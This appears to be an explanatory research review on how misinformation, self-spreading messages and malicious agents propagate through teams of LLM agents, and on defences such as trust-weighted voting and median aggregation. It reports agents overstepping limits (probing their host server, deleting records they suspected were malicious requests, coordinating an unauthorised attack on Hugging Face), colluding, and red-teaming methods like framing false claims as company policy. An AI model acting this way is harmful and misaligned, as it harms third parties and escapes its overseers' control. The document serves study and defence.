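Ju and colleagues then stored the chat transcripts in a retrieval database and questioned honest agents outside the chatroom. Both kinds of claim still influenced the answers, even though the altered agent was gone. A real archive would probably also contain correct documents on the same subjects, and an agent that retrieved those too might be harder to mislead.

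### Honest mistakes and deliberate lies

A false claim can enter a group without an adversary, for example when an honest agent reads an unreliable web page. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, gave a misleading passage to one, two or all three members of a group, none of whom had been told to deceive. The agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B and debated questions of common sense, morality and fact for up to five turns.

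To isolate the effect of discussion, Becker and colleagues compared each debate with a vote among three separate runs of the same model, where as many runs read the passage as agents did in the debate. When one agent was misinformed, debate was never significantly more accurate than the vote, and on the moral questions it was 7–12 percentage points less accurate. The honest majority usually won by outvoting the misinformed agent rather than convincing it.

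When two or all three agents were misinformed, debate was up to 24 points more accurate than the separate vote. But when all three had read the passage, groups still scored 16–45 points below a single agent that hadn't. A shared memory could make this worst case more common, because every later agent may retrieve the same false note.

When an uninformed agent disagreed with a peer, it was no more likely to adopt the peer's answer if the peer was misinformed than if the peer was also uninformed. But misinformed agents disagreed with a given peer in 50–93% of cases, compared with 7–39% for uninformed agents, so they had more opportunities to change a peer's answer. Other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer more often when it spoke last (24–62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%).

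True information sometimes had an advantage over false information. On the common-sense questions, giving a true passage to one agent produced 48–81% of the improvement from giving it to all three. Giving a false passage to one agent caused only 25–28% of the loss from giving it to all three. The difference was smaller on factual questions and absent for GLM-4.7-Flash.

The debates used only passages that two models had judged misleading. On the common-sense and moral questions, the other passages did a seventh to a third as much damage to a single agent. Many ordinary errors would therefore probably do less damage than these results suggest.

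A liar can also choose how to present a claim. Xie and colleagues inserted one false claim into a message in six popular frameworks for building groups of agents. When stated plainly, the claim almost never affected the final result, except on one type of task in one framework, where it succeeded 46.7% of the time. When they presented it as company policy or an urgent security matter, it succeeded in about 77–100% of tasks in five frameworks and 32–52% in the sixth.

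This is a much larger advantage than Becker and colleagues' misinformed agents had, but the claims also differed. A model could often answer Becker and colleagues' questions from its own knowledge, whereas Xie and colleagues' attacks could concern project details, such as which source to use, that a listener may have no independent way to check.

An innocent error can spread just as widely if it comes from a trusted source. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues put an outdated notice about moving a data source into the instructions of the first agent to act. The notice spread to every agent in five of the six frameworks, some of which included a reviewer. It didn't need the persuasive wording that the false messages did, perhaps because agents rarely question their own instructions. The researchers planted the notice to imitate an accidental error, so the experiment doesn't show how often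 such errors occur.

How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In two frameworks where a supervisor coordinates several workers, an error that began with the supervisor reached all agents. One that began with a worker reached only 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct with time. The number of rounds containing the error rose from 1.0 when they intervened at step 2 to 3.9 when they intervened at step 6. However, this measure counts the faulty work produced before the correction, so it would rise with any delay. A later correction leaves more to repair, but this result doesn't show that agents resist it.

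### Ideas that ask to be passed on

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead agents to pass them on after adopting them. They seeded agents with one of four causes: the welfare of whales, the welfare of AI systems, the dominance of one country, or the supremacy of AI over people. To find effective messages, they had a model write variations of the seeded agent's instructions and kept the versions that spread best.

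In the first set-up, six agents worked on a shared coding project. One was the seeded agent, which could only send private messages. At the end, the program warned the other agents that it was about to erase their conversations, and it let them write a final note to memory. An agent counted as a convert only if its memory file clearly advocated the cause.

Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted the message about AI supremacy, but it spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B. The harmless causes spread more widely. When the seeded agent could reach only one teammate, which then had to convince the rest, few agents adopted any of the causes.

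Some Gemini agents abandoned their coding tasks to work for AI supremacy. In one of 20 trials, they ran a network command to probe the server that hosted them. They much more often wrote files to preserve or spread the message. None of these actions caused harm outside the experiment.

The second set-up tested whether an idea could survive after the program erased the conversation. Each agent had an ordinary memory file and a "soul" file, whose contents the program added to the agent's instructions at the start of every session. After two agents exchanged messages, only these files remained. A converted agent later met a new agent, which could be converted in turn and pass the idea on.

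For this test, Papadopoulos and colleagues also used messages that asked for a specific action, from writing a cryptocurrency advertisement to deleting files. The table shows what happened when a converted agent met the next one, depending on where the converted agent had stored the message.

| Where the message was stored | Share of converted agents | Next agent converted | Converted agent didn't pass it on | Next agent didn't adopt it |
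|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soul file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files only | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Messages outside the soul file usually stopped spreading because the agent ignored or overlooked them in its next session. Whether a message persists may therefore depend more on whether the agent reads it automatically than on whether the agent stores it.

The causes that the messages promoted often changed as agents restated them. A message about the rights of AI systems became an appeal to remember a "chain of minds", with no claims about rights. One about American dominance became a message of concern for computer infrastructure. These weaker versions spread about as well as the originals, so a community can keep repeating a message that no longer serves the first persuader's purpose. Messages that asked agents to copy the text exactly changed much less.

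Resistance varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed the message from its own soul file and warned the next agent, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the action messages as Claude Haiku 4.5. Both set-ups made it easier for ideas to spread, since agents had little history of their own and, in the chain, could edit their own instructions. When agents in the chain had coding tasks, the messages spread less because the tasks distracted converted agents from passing them on.

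Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the soul file stopped the spread almost completely, even when the researchers developed new messages to overcome it. Some warned agents also convinced the converted agent to remove the message. Becker and colleagues' warning that extra information might be unreliable was less effective. When all three agents were misinformed and voted on the answer, it raised accuracy by up to 18 points, only part of what they had lost. An instruction to copy and forward a message is probably easier to recognise than a plausible false fact.

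### Infection, recovery and the reproduction number

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies a model of disease to the spread of unsafe behaviour among agents. A susceptible agent hasn't encountered the behaviour. An exposed agent has received it in a message or file but hasn't acted on it. An infected agent acts on it or passes it on. A recovered agent has stopped, either by correcting itself or because someone intervened, but it isn't immune. The same equations could describe how a false claim spreads.

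The first case can arise by accident. If an agent begins the behaviour with probability p at each of M independent decisions, then:

> chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − p)ᴹ

If each decision independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in 10,000 decisions is about 63%. Rare mistakes are therefore likely to occur somewhere in a large system.

Whether the behaviour then spreads depends on the reproduction number, R₀, which is the average number of agents that one infected agent infects:

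> R₀ = λ × q ÷ γ

Here λ is the rate at which an infected agent passes material to others, q is the probability that a recipient adopts it and γ is the rate of recovery. Suppose an infected agent contacts four others an hour and recovers after half an hour on average, so that γ is 2 per hour. If 40% of recipients adopt the behaviour, then:

> R₀ = 4 × 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.8

Each infected agent infects fewer than one other on average, so the outbreak eventually ends. The expected total, including the first agent, is:

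> 1 ÷ (1 − R₀) = 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5

If recovery took an hour instead, γ would be 1 and R₀ would be 1.6. The outbreak could still die out early by chance, but it could also grow until few susceptible agents remained. With half-hour recovery, halving the adoption rate to 20% would lower R₀ to 0.4 and the expected total to about 1.7.

The chain experiment gives a rough idea of how many contacts an idea would need to spread. An agent with a message in its soul file converted the next agent 55% of the time, so R₀ would exceed 1 if the agent met at least two new agents before recovering. When the message was only in other files, the rate was 17%, and the agent would need to meet at least six. The messages were selected for their ability to spread, so most claims would need more contacts.

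Xie and colleagues' model has a similar threshold. A claim held by a few agents should spread if βρ is greater than δ, where ρ depends on the network. If every agent reads the same number of others, ρ is that number. For five agents that all read one another, βρ is 0.37 × 4 = 1.48, far above the estimated δ of 0.025. The rule can fail in a chain where messages travel in only one direction. There, ρ is zero, so the rule predicts no sustained growth, but a claim can still travel from the first agent to the last. In the groups that Xie and colleagues modelled as chains, the claim reached 92% of agents.

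Nobody has measured all the quantities needed to calculate R₀ for a working system. Wu and colleagues measured something close to q by giving agents a record of unfinished harmful work and telling them to continue. In four model configurations, agents carried out the harmful action in 40–95% of 20 scenarios, compared with 0–5% during normal tasks. But the record appeared as the agent's own earlier work rather than a message from a peer, and another model with weakened safeguards had written it. The experiment also didn't test whether the agent would pass the behaviour on to other agents.

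### Staged and deployed communities

All of these adoption rates come from experiments in which researchers planted the claim or behaviour and chose which agents would encounter it. There is much less evidence from deployed communities.

Papadopoulos and colleagues studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of participants at its peak. They found several attempts to start self-spreading messages, but no evidence that any had been very successful. They also built a local imitation of the site, where messages failed to spread by persuasion alone. The agents were more suspicious of social media posts, and unrelated posts diluted the message.

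A more serious case occurred outside a staged community in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

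The incident shows that agents with separate assignments can coordinate on a large scale through stored messages. It is weaker evidence about how false claims spread, because the agents shared strategies as well as factual claims. Wu and colleagues also point out that agents may have found the board independently or through common inputs, so it isn't clear that the behaviour spread from one agent to the rest.

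## How a malicious agent leads a team into harmful actions

When a group debates a question, every agent works on the same problem, and the majority can outvote one that is wrong. Teams that carry out tasks usually divide the work instead. In a software team, for example, a planner writes a specification, a coder writes a program to match it, and a tester checks the program. The coder takes the specification as its instructions, with no vote on whether to follow it, and may see nothing else. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* covers workflows of this kind, in which later agents see only what earlier ones produced.

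### Persuasion, obedience and bad input

Suppose a malicious planner gets a coder to write a program that deletes a company's backups. The planner may have persuaded the coder by claiming, for example, that the backups were duplicates. Or the coder may have obeyed without needing a reason, because it was prompted to carry out the planner's instructions. Or the coder may have been doing its ordinary job using a false list of unused folders from the planner, which it had no way to check.

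The backups are gone in all three cases, so counting harmful actions can't distinguish between them. To tell them apart, an experimenter could remove the reasons from the planner's message, or have an agent without authority send it, and see whether the coder still complies. Studies of teams seldom make these comparisons, so they are better evidence of how much damage a malicious agent can do than of how persuasive it is.

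An agent can also harm its team without convincing anyone. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues simulated teams that manage a shared resource and found that uncooperative agents could destabilise the teams or make them collapse.

### Agents with harmful personalities

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PsySafe*, gave agents harmful personality traits, based on the opposites of six moral principles from psychology. They put the traits in the user's message, in the agents' own standing instructions, or in both. The agents mostly ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo in four popular frameworks, and worked on 200 ordinary tasks and 659 dangerous requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged whether each agent's behaviour was dangerous, which gave two measures:

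> process danger rate = tasks in which any agent behaves dangerously at some point ÷ all tasks

> joint danger rate = tasks in which every agent behaves dangerously in a given round ÷ all tasks

The table shows the process danger rate and then the joint danger rate on the ordinary tasks. The joint danger rate is for the last round, which was the third in Camel and AutoGen and the only one in the other two.

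| Framework | No attack | Traits in the user's message | Traits in both places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camel | 5.6% / 0.0% | 94.9% / 2.6% | 98.0% / 28.1% |
| AutoGen | 2.0% / 0.0% | 99.5% / 19.9% | 100.0% / 41.3% |
| MetaGPT | 0.0% / 0.0% | 2.6% / 0.0% | 57.0% / 2.1% |
| AutoGPT | 0.0% / 0.0% | 94.4% / 60.2% | 94.9% / 66.8% |

In Camel, two of the three agents never read the user's message directly, so it provides the closest test of whether one corrupted agent corrupts the rest. When only that message contained the traits, at least one agent behaved dangerously in nearly every task, but all three did so in just 2.6%. In AutoGen, where both agents read the message, both behaved dangerously in 19.9% of tasks. This suggests that agents became dangerous mainly by reading the harmful instructions themselves. The comparison is rough, though, because the frameworks differ in other ways and two agents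 are more likely to both misbehave than three are to all misbehave.

A smaller test with 60 ordinary tasks supports the same conclusion. Repeating the harmful message after each agent spoke raised AutoGen's joint danger rate from 15.0% to 53.3%.

Openly dangerous requests made teams more cautious in some frameworks. With traits in both places, AutoGen's joint danger rate in the third round was 7.5% on dangerous requests, compared with 41.3% on ordinary tasks. The rate also tended to fall from one round to the next. Zhang and colleagues think harmful text builds up in the conversation until it triggers the model's safety training.

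The agents also took a personality test, rating how well 12 descriptions of manipulative, callous or self-important behaviour fit them, for a total score between 12 and 108. Unattacked teams averaged about 26 to 37, while teams with traits in both places averaged 77 to 88 on ordinary tasks. Agents with higher scores generally behaved more dangerously, but a GPT-4 Turbo team averaged 99 and its agents never all behaved dangerously in the same round of an ordinary task. An agent told to be callous will probably describe itself as callous, so the score may partly measure how well it follows its instructions.

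As a defence, Zhang and colleagues gave each agent the test before it acted and had a "doctor" agent rewrite the instructions of any agent that scored too high. In the smaller set of ordinary tasks, this lowered the joint danger rate in the third round from 45.0% to zero and the process danger rate from 100% to 21.6%. A "police" agent that criticised dangerous output lowered the joint rate to 15.0%, but at least one agent still behaved dangerously in every task. Filtering the user's message with GPT-4 lowered the joint rate only to 38.3%.

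The doctor works well partly because it can edit the instructions that contain the harmful traits. It couldn't do this for an agent that another company runs. The passing score was 20, well below the average of an unattacked team, so the doctor would often rewrite harmless agents' instructions too.

### One request, five agents

In *MASTER*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar attack on newer models and a wider range of teams. A program built teams of five agents for fields such as health care, education and data management, and gave each agent a role and a set of connections. The attacker, acting as a user, learned the team's roles and connections, planted harmful traits suited to the field, and then set a task that activated those traits.

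A judging model measured the share of the agents' dialogue that was harmful. This share never exceeded 20% in the first round, apparently because only one of the five agents had spoken. Multiplying the first-round share by five therefore estimates how often that agent complied.

| Model | Harmful, round 1 | Implied rate for the first agent | Harmful, round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.8% | 99% | 99.9% |
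| Qwen2.5-32B | 20.0% | 100% | 97.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.8% | 94% | 91.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 15.0% | 75% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o | 19.7% | 99% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.3% | 77% | 44.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.1% | 41% | 36.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 25% | 28.2% |

For six of the eight models, the team's final rate is within five points of the first agent's. This could happen without persuasion, because each agent receives the user's original request along with its neighbours' messages. Five copies of one model that read the same malicious request would comply at about the same rate even if they saw none of one another's messages. With GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, the final rate is much lower than the first agent's, the opposite of what one would expect if the first agent were persuasive.

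In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, information about roles and connections mainly changed the kind of harm, although they say it makes the attack more successful. The full attack had a success rate of 96.4% in the eighth round. Without information about roles, the rate was 99.5%, but the agents' harmful behaviour fitted their jobs less well. Without information about connections, the rate stayed at 96.4%, but a score for how well the agents cooperated in doing harm fell from 87 to 41.

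Two defences worked well in teams running on GPT-4o, where attacks had a 77.1% success rate without a defence. Supervising the most important agents more closely lowered the rate to 9.0%, and adapting the team's set-up in advance to the risks of its field lowered it to 6.5%. These agents only produced text, so the results don't show how often they would have carried out harmful actions with real tools.

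### Which structure is safest?

In the MASTER experiments, attacks succeeded most often, on average, against hierarchical teams, followed by teams in which every agent was connected to every other, and least often against chains. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ranked the structures in almost the reverse order in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*.

The researchers put one faulty agent into each of six existing systems, running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. They either rewrote the agent's role so that it would make subtle mistakes or used a program to insert mistakes into its messages. The tasks were programming, maths, translation and text evaluation.

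| Structure | How the agents communicate | Drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | One agent oversees others, which can discuss the task | 5.5% |
| Flat | All agents exchange messages | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

The hierarchy's advantage over the flat structure is uncertain, because the paper's conclusion lists the hierarchy's losses as 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, instead of 5.5%. The linear structure did much worse than the hierarchy whichever of these figures is used.

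The harmful influence entered at different points in the two studies. In the hierarchical systems that Huang and colleagues tested, the faulty agent was a debater or a problem-solver, and a judge or critic gave the final result. The judge could compare the faulty agent's work with another agent's, whereas an agent in a chain often sees only one version. In the MASTER experiments, the malicious request entered through a fixed starting agent and went on to every agent that became active. A hierarchy may therefore limit the harm from a faulty worker but help a malicious instruction reach the whole team. The studies also measured different outcomes, since Huang and colleagues scored completed tasks and the MASTER experiments counted harmful text.

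Huang and colleagues found some support for this explanation when they made the agents that assign work faulty. In Camel, the programming score was 25.3 when the agent giving instructions was faulty and 29.3 when the agent following them was. In MetaGPT, the scores were 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer. The differences are small, but they agree with Abedini and colleagues' finding that an adversary does the most damage from the hub of a star network. Camel's assistant also had trouble recognising harmful instructions because its role is to follow them, so its failure is closer to obedience than to persuasion.

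One example from Huang and colleagues does involve persuasion. A reviewing agent found an error in a program, but accepted the same program when a comment claimed that the bug had been fixed. They report that such comments could mislead all six systems. The comment gave no evidence, so this resembles the earlier finding by Tan and colleagues that a bare assertion accounts for most of a message's effect.

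Faulty agents reduced performance most in programming, by 22.6%, compared with 9.9% in maths and about 5% in the other two tasks. Some systems improved when a program inserted mistakes. In one case, another agent noticed an obvious mistake and asked the coder to fix it, and the coder also corrected an older error. An adversary may therefore do more harm if its mistakes are hard to notice.

### Speaking in turn

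Agents in a chain also have to act one after another. *When Allies Turn Foes* (Zhang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) tested how the order of communication affects an adversary's success, measured by wrong answers rather than harmful actions. In "one-by-one" discussions, each agent read the previous agents' messages before replying, even in the first round. In "simultaneous" discussions, all agents replied at once and read one another's messages only in the next round. In a third method, agents answered independently in the first round and took turns afterwards.

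Their measure, the System Defense Index, combines how often honest agents avoid the adversary's answer with how long they hold out:

> index = share of honest answers that differ from the adversary's × (average round of first adoption ÷ (number of rounds + 1))

If a single honest agent adopts the adversary's answer in the last of three rounds, the index is 2/3 × 3/4 = 0.5. If it never does, the round of first adoption counts as 4, and the index is 1.

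With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the index was highest for simultaneous discussion and lowest for one-by-one discussion. The true gap may be even larger, because the index excludes honest agents that give the adversary's answer in the first round, and when agents speak in turn, the adversary may already have persuaded some of them.

Larger teams generally lost less accuracy. The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the first round to the third with one adversary, when agents answered independently and then took turns.

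| Model | One honest agent | Three honest agents | Five honest agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −58 | −34 | −17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −58 | −16 | −6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −52 | −13 | −8 |
| QwQ-32B | −14 | −2 | −5 |

Honest agents were also harder to mislead if they had agreed on an answer before the adversary joined, so a designer could have agents work independently before they share anything. That is often impossible when agents divide a task, since a tester can't test a program before the coder has written it. The extra agents in this experiment all worked on the same question, so adding agents with other jobs may not help.

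### Teams that use tools

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested teams that could take simulated actions, such as posting an article or deleting records. Each team had four specialists in law, finance, health care, education or news. The benchmark has 300 attack cases, and the ten models tested included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-32B, all of which newer models have since surpassed.

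One of the six attacks uses a Byzantine agent. In distributed computing, a Byzantine participant may behave in any way, including telling different lies to different peers. Kavathekar and colleagues use the term more narrowly for an agent that gives wrong, inconsistent or irrelevant output or sabotages its tools. They state that the attack doesn't rely on persuasion.

These are the average success rates across the ten models for three of the attacks, with three ways of organising the team in a framework called AutoGen:

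| Attack | Central coordinator | Fixed turns | Agents choose who goes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's request falsely claims to come from an authority | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| One Byzantine agent | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Colluding agents | 4% | 13% | 3% |

For individual models, the Byzantine agent's success rate ranged from 20% to 70%. The agent may have caused some of the harm itself, without any honest agent doing something harmful. How the team was organised made little difference on average.

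False authority was much more effective, which suggests that agents often obey whoever appears to be in charge. They can do so even when they recognise the danger. One agent noted that a request to delete all quiz records might be malicious, then deleted them. Persuasion is a poor explanation for this, because the agent hadn't come to believe that the request was harmless.

Kavathekar and colleagues also report that teams were safer in a second framework, CrewAI, which assigns tasks in advance. Much of that advantage comes from one model, Llama-3.1-8B, which refused far more often there. When that model is excluded, centrally coordinated teams running on the same six models average safety scores of 30.5 in CrewAI and 30.9 in AutoGen.

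### Agents that appear cooperative

*Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied malicious agents that stay fluent, polite and consistent with their roles, unlike a Byzantine agent, whose nonsense may be easy to notice. These malicious agents can argue for a defensible but inferior solution, present false information as accepted practice, or shift the team towards a different task. In one example, a user asks the team to solve a programming problem, but the malicious agent draws attention to a related one. The other agents build on its suggestion and finish the wrong program.

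Leading a team into harmful actions is closer to persuasion than most other attacks on teams, because the malicious agent has to make its suggestions seem reasonable to its peers. It doesn't need authority over them. Xie and colleagues tested such attacks on teams with a central coordinator, teams of equals and teams with several layers. The attacks disrupted all three, to different degrees, on tests of general knowledge, maths, programming and biography. The researchers also report that existing defences often miss such agents.

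A fourth strategy is to delay the team by raising minor concerns and demanding more checks. The final result may still be correct, so measuring accuracy would not reveal the attack. But the extra checks take time and raise computing costs, which matters to a company that pays for every word its agents generate.

Xie and colleagues' defence questions each agent in stages, using a personality test and an interrogation technique, and compares the agent's answers with its behaviour. Once the system identifies a malicious agent, it can remove the agent or guide it back to its assigned role.

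### Several agents acting together

Colluding agents had a low success rate in the TAMAS experiments, often because one agent completed its part and another didn't, so the result doesn't mean that collusion is ineffective. *GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared collusion with individual attacks more directly, on five datasets and four network structures, and found that collusion raised the success rate by up to 15%.

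Agents can also coordinate harmful actions outside such experiments, as OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a joint effort that lasted several days. This is evidence that the agents coordinated, but not that one of them persuaded the others to attack.

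## Whether weighting votes by trust limits a persuader

A group that can't keep a persuader out may still be able to limit how much the persuader's votes and messages count. Most proposals for doing this borrow from distributed computing, where engineers have for decades designed systems that keep working when some computers fail or send false information.

### Byzantine agreement

In 1982, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease used a story about generals who surround a city and communicate by messenger to describe the basic problem. A commander orders the others to attack or retreat, but any general, including the commander, may be a traitor. All the loyal generals must carry out the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's order.

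With three generals, one traitor can make this impossible. Suppose a loyal lieutenant receives the order to attack, and the other lieutenant claims to have received an order to retreat. Either the commander gave conflicting orders or the other lieutenant is lying, and the loyal one can't tell which.

A fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant now has three reports, its own order and the orders the other two say they received, and follows the majority. If one lieutenant is the traitor, the loyal ones still have two true reports each. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants report honestly, so they have the same information and make the same decision. In general, a group of n generals can tolerate f traitors only if:

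> n ≥ 3f + 1

The one-third limit applies when the generals can all message one another directly, messages arrive unaltered and on time, and receivers know who sent a message but can't prove it to anyone else. If the generals can add unforgeable signatures to their messages, a traitor can no longer misreport an order, and the limit disappears.

Two other features of the problem matter more for language models. First, loyal generals can all agree on a foolish order, so agreement doesn't show that an answer is true. Second, a loyal general follows the procedure whatever it hears, so a traitor can send it false reports but can't turn it into another traitor. In a debate, the procedure requires each agent to reconsider its answer after reading the others, which lets a persuader turn loyal agents into traitors.

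The groups that Ju and colleagues attacked had three honest agents and one insider, so they met the condition with n = 4 and f = 1. Meeting it gave them no protection, because the condition only means that a suitable procedure exists, and ordinary debate isn't one. If the insider persuades one honest agent to argue for the wrong answer, two of the four are in effect faulty, and a group needs at least seven agents to tolerate two faulty ones.

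### Votes weighted by quality and trust

Classical protocols usually give every participant one vote. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* that this is a poor fit for language models, which differ widely in ability and reliability. In their method, WBFT, each model rates the others on answer quality and trustworthiness, and these ratings determine how much each model's vote counts.

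In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025), a different leader each round proposes its own answer. The other models vote for it only if they rate it above their own answers, and it passes if the votes for it carry more than two-thirds of the weight. In simulations, Luo and colleagues found that WBFT was more secure and efficient than existing protocols and that the network gave better answers than a single model.

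The weights help only while an adversary has a poor record. Suppose four models hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the weight. An adversary with 10% can't block a proposal that the others support, but one that has earned the 40% can block every proposal, because the others hold only 60%, which is not enough to pass one.

The models rate one another, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that malicious models may do so dishonestly. A persuader may not need to give dishonest ratings, since honest models that find its answers convincing will raise its weight. WBFT also restricts voting to a core of models, chosen partly for their trust scores. This speeds up decisions but leaves a persuader with fewer voters to convince.

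A persuader would gain even more from becoming leader, because the whole group would then consider its answer, much as it would with an adversary at the hub of a star network. In BlockAgents, a 2024 system by Chen and others that Jo also describes, the leader's proposal goes through several rounds of debate until it wins a majority or the system picks a new leader. Jo objects to leaders because several bad ones in a row can delay a decision, and because a mediocre proposal can pass when another agent has a better answer.

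### The median and its limits

Jo's alternative, DecentLLMs, has no leader. Worker agents each answer the question, evaluator agents score every answer, and the system combines the scores so that extreme ones have limited effect.

The way scores are combined matters. Suppose four honest evaluators score the right answer 6, 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, and the wrong answer 4, 4, 5 and 4. An adversary gives the right answer 0 and the wrong one 10.

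> mean: 25 ÷ 5 = 5.0 for the right answer, 27 ÷ 5 = 5.4 for the wrong one

> median: 6 for the right answer, 4 for the wrong one

Using the median score instead of the mean stops a single adversary from steering the group, because one evaluator can't move the middle score very far.

Now suppose the adversary also persuades two of the honest evaluators, who score the right answer 2 and the wrong one 8. The median is now 2 for the right answer and 8 for the wrong one, so it fails as well. The median works if fewer than half of the evaluators are faulty, but persuasion adds to that number:

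> faulty evaluators = adversaries + honest evaluators they have persuaded

If the adversary has a 20% chance of persuading each honest evaluator, independently of the others, it has an 18% chance of persuading at least two of the four. With eight honest evaluators, it must persuade at least four, and its chance of doing so falls to about 6%. If it has a 50% chance of persuading each one, the larger panel only lowers its chance of success from 69% to 64%. A larger panel also helps less if the evaluators are copies of one model.

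In DecentLLMs, each evaluator gives an answer five scores from 0 to 20, for qualities such as factual accuracy and sound logic. The program treats each evaluator's scores as a point in space and finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the others. Agents sign their messages and the network delivers them on time, so Jo assumes only an honest majority rather than the two-thirds that classical protocols need.

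Jo demonstrates this on one exam question with ten workers and nine evaluators. One dishonest evaluator gave a malicious worker's answer 100 and every other answer 0. DecentLLMs chose a correct answer with a combined score of 88.2, while the malicious answer scored 28.5. Jo then added more dishonest evaluators to the eight honest ones. The system still chose a correct answer with six dishonest evaluators, but chose the malicious answer with seven.

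Jo treats seven dishonest evaluators as beyond the method's limit, although the eight honest ones are still a majority. The method probably failed because the seven gave identical scores while the honest evaluators disagreed, which pulls the geometric median towards the dishonest group.

Jo published the individual scores, which show how much the median contributed. A plain average of the same scores would have chosen correctly with five dishonest evaluators and failed with six, so the median withstood only one more dishonest evaluator than the average would have. Both did well because the malicious answer was easy to spot. Jo had made it by inserting advertisements and changing numbers, and the honest evaluators gave it an average of 23 out of 100, compared with 89 for the winner.

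A plausible mistake would have been much harder to stop. One honest worker gave a wrong answer that the honest evaluators scored at 80 on average. If the one dishonest evaluator had scored that answer 100 and the other answers 0, it would have beaten the winner by 82.6 to 78.9 on the mean of the total scores and by 85 to 84 on their ordinary median. The geometric median might have given a different result, since it uses the five separate scores.

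Jo also reports 71% accuracy for DecentLLMs on 100 exam questions, compared with 64% for voting with a two-thirds quorum and 50% for majority voting. But Jo didn't run the two voting systems in full, and instead assumed they would accept an answer about a third or halfway down the evaluators' ranking. The comparison therefore shows that higher-scoring answers are more often correct, but not how much better DecentLLMs is than a real system with a leader.

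The workers in DecentLLMs never read one another's answers, so a persuader among them can't change what the others answer. Jo chose this design to reduce hallucinations (invented facts) and doesn't present it as protection against persuasion, but it may be the system's strongest such protection. It also needn't reduce accuracy, since Choi and colleagues found that a vote on agents' first answers did at least as well as debate. However, the evaluators read each worker's reasoning, so a persuader can still try to sway them. Jo suggests that future versions could let workers or evaluators debate, which would give a persuader a chance to influence the agents it debates with.

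### Filtering messages during the discussion

A weighted vote comes at the end of the discussion, when honest agents may already have changed their answers. Other methods are designed to hide unreliable messages before the agents read them.

The oldest of these is W-MSR, which LeBlanc and others published in 2013 for networks whose members exchange numbers. Each member discards up to F of the highest values above its own and up to F of the lowest values below it, then averages the rest with its own. Suppose a sensor measures 20 degrees and receives 19, 21 and 90 from its neighbours. With F = 1, it discards 90 and 19 and moves to 20.5. Because the method doesn't use confidence scores, an adversary gains nothing by faking confidence. But an adversary can avoid the filter by sending a value that isn't extreme. The filter also doesn't suit answers to exam questions, which have no highest or lowest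 value to discard.

In CP-WBFT, a 2026 method by Zheng and others, agents revise their answers to match more confident neighbours, and the system then returns the answer with the highest average confidence. One version estimates confidence from a model's internal activity, which requires access to every model, including the adversary's. The other uses the confidence each agent reports, so an adversary can claim to be certain.

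In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested that weakness and proposed an alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus. Each agent rates its own answer and every answer it receives from 0 to 1. It discards up to F of the lowest-rated messages, but only those it rates below its own answer. It then revises its answer after reading the remaining messages and their scores.

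Lee and colleagues compared the two methods in groups of seven. Their adversaries repeated a weaker model's answers and claimed a confidence of 1.0. The table shows the accuracy of the stronger honest agents before and after six rounds in which every agent could read all the others.

| Test and model | Adversaries | With CP-WBFT | With SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, GPT-4o mini | 1 | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
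| Common sense, GPT-5 | 1 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| AIME maths contest, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT maths contest, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

With CP-WBFT, one agent that falsely claimed to be certain could ruin the results of a group of much better agents, even without arguing well. GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent model, solved every contest problem alone but then abandoned nine in ten of its correct answers. The first test had only 100 problems and the second only 30, but the differences are too large to be chance.

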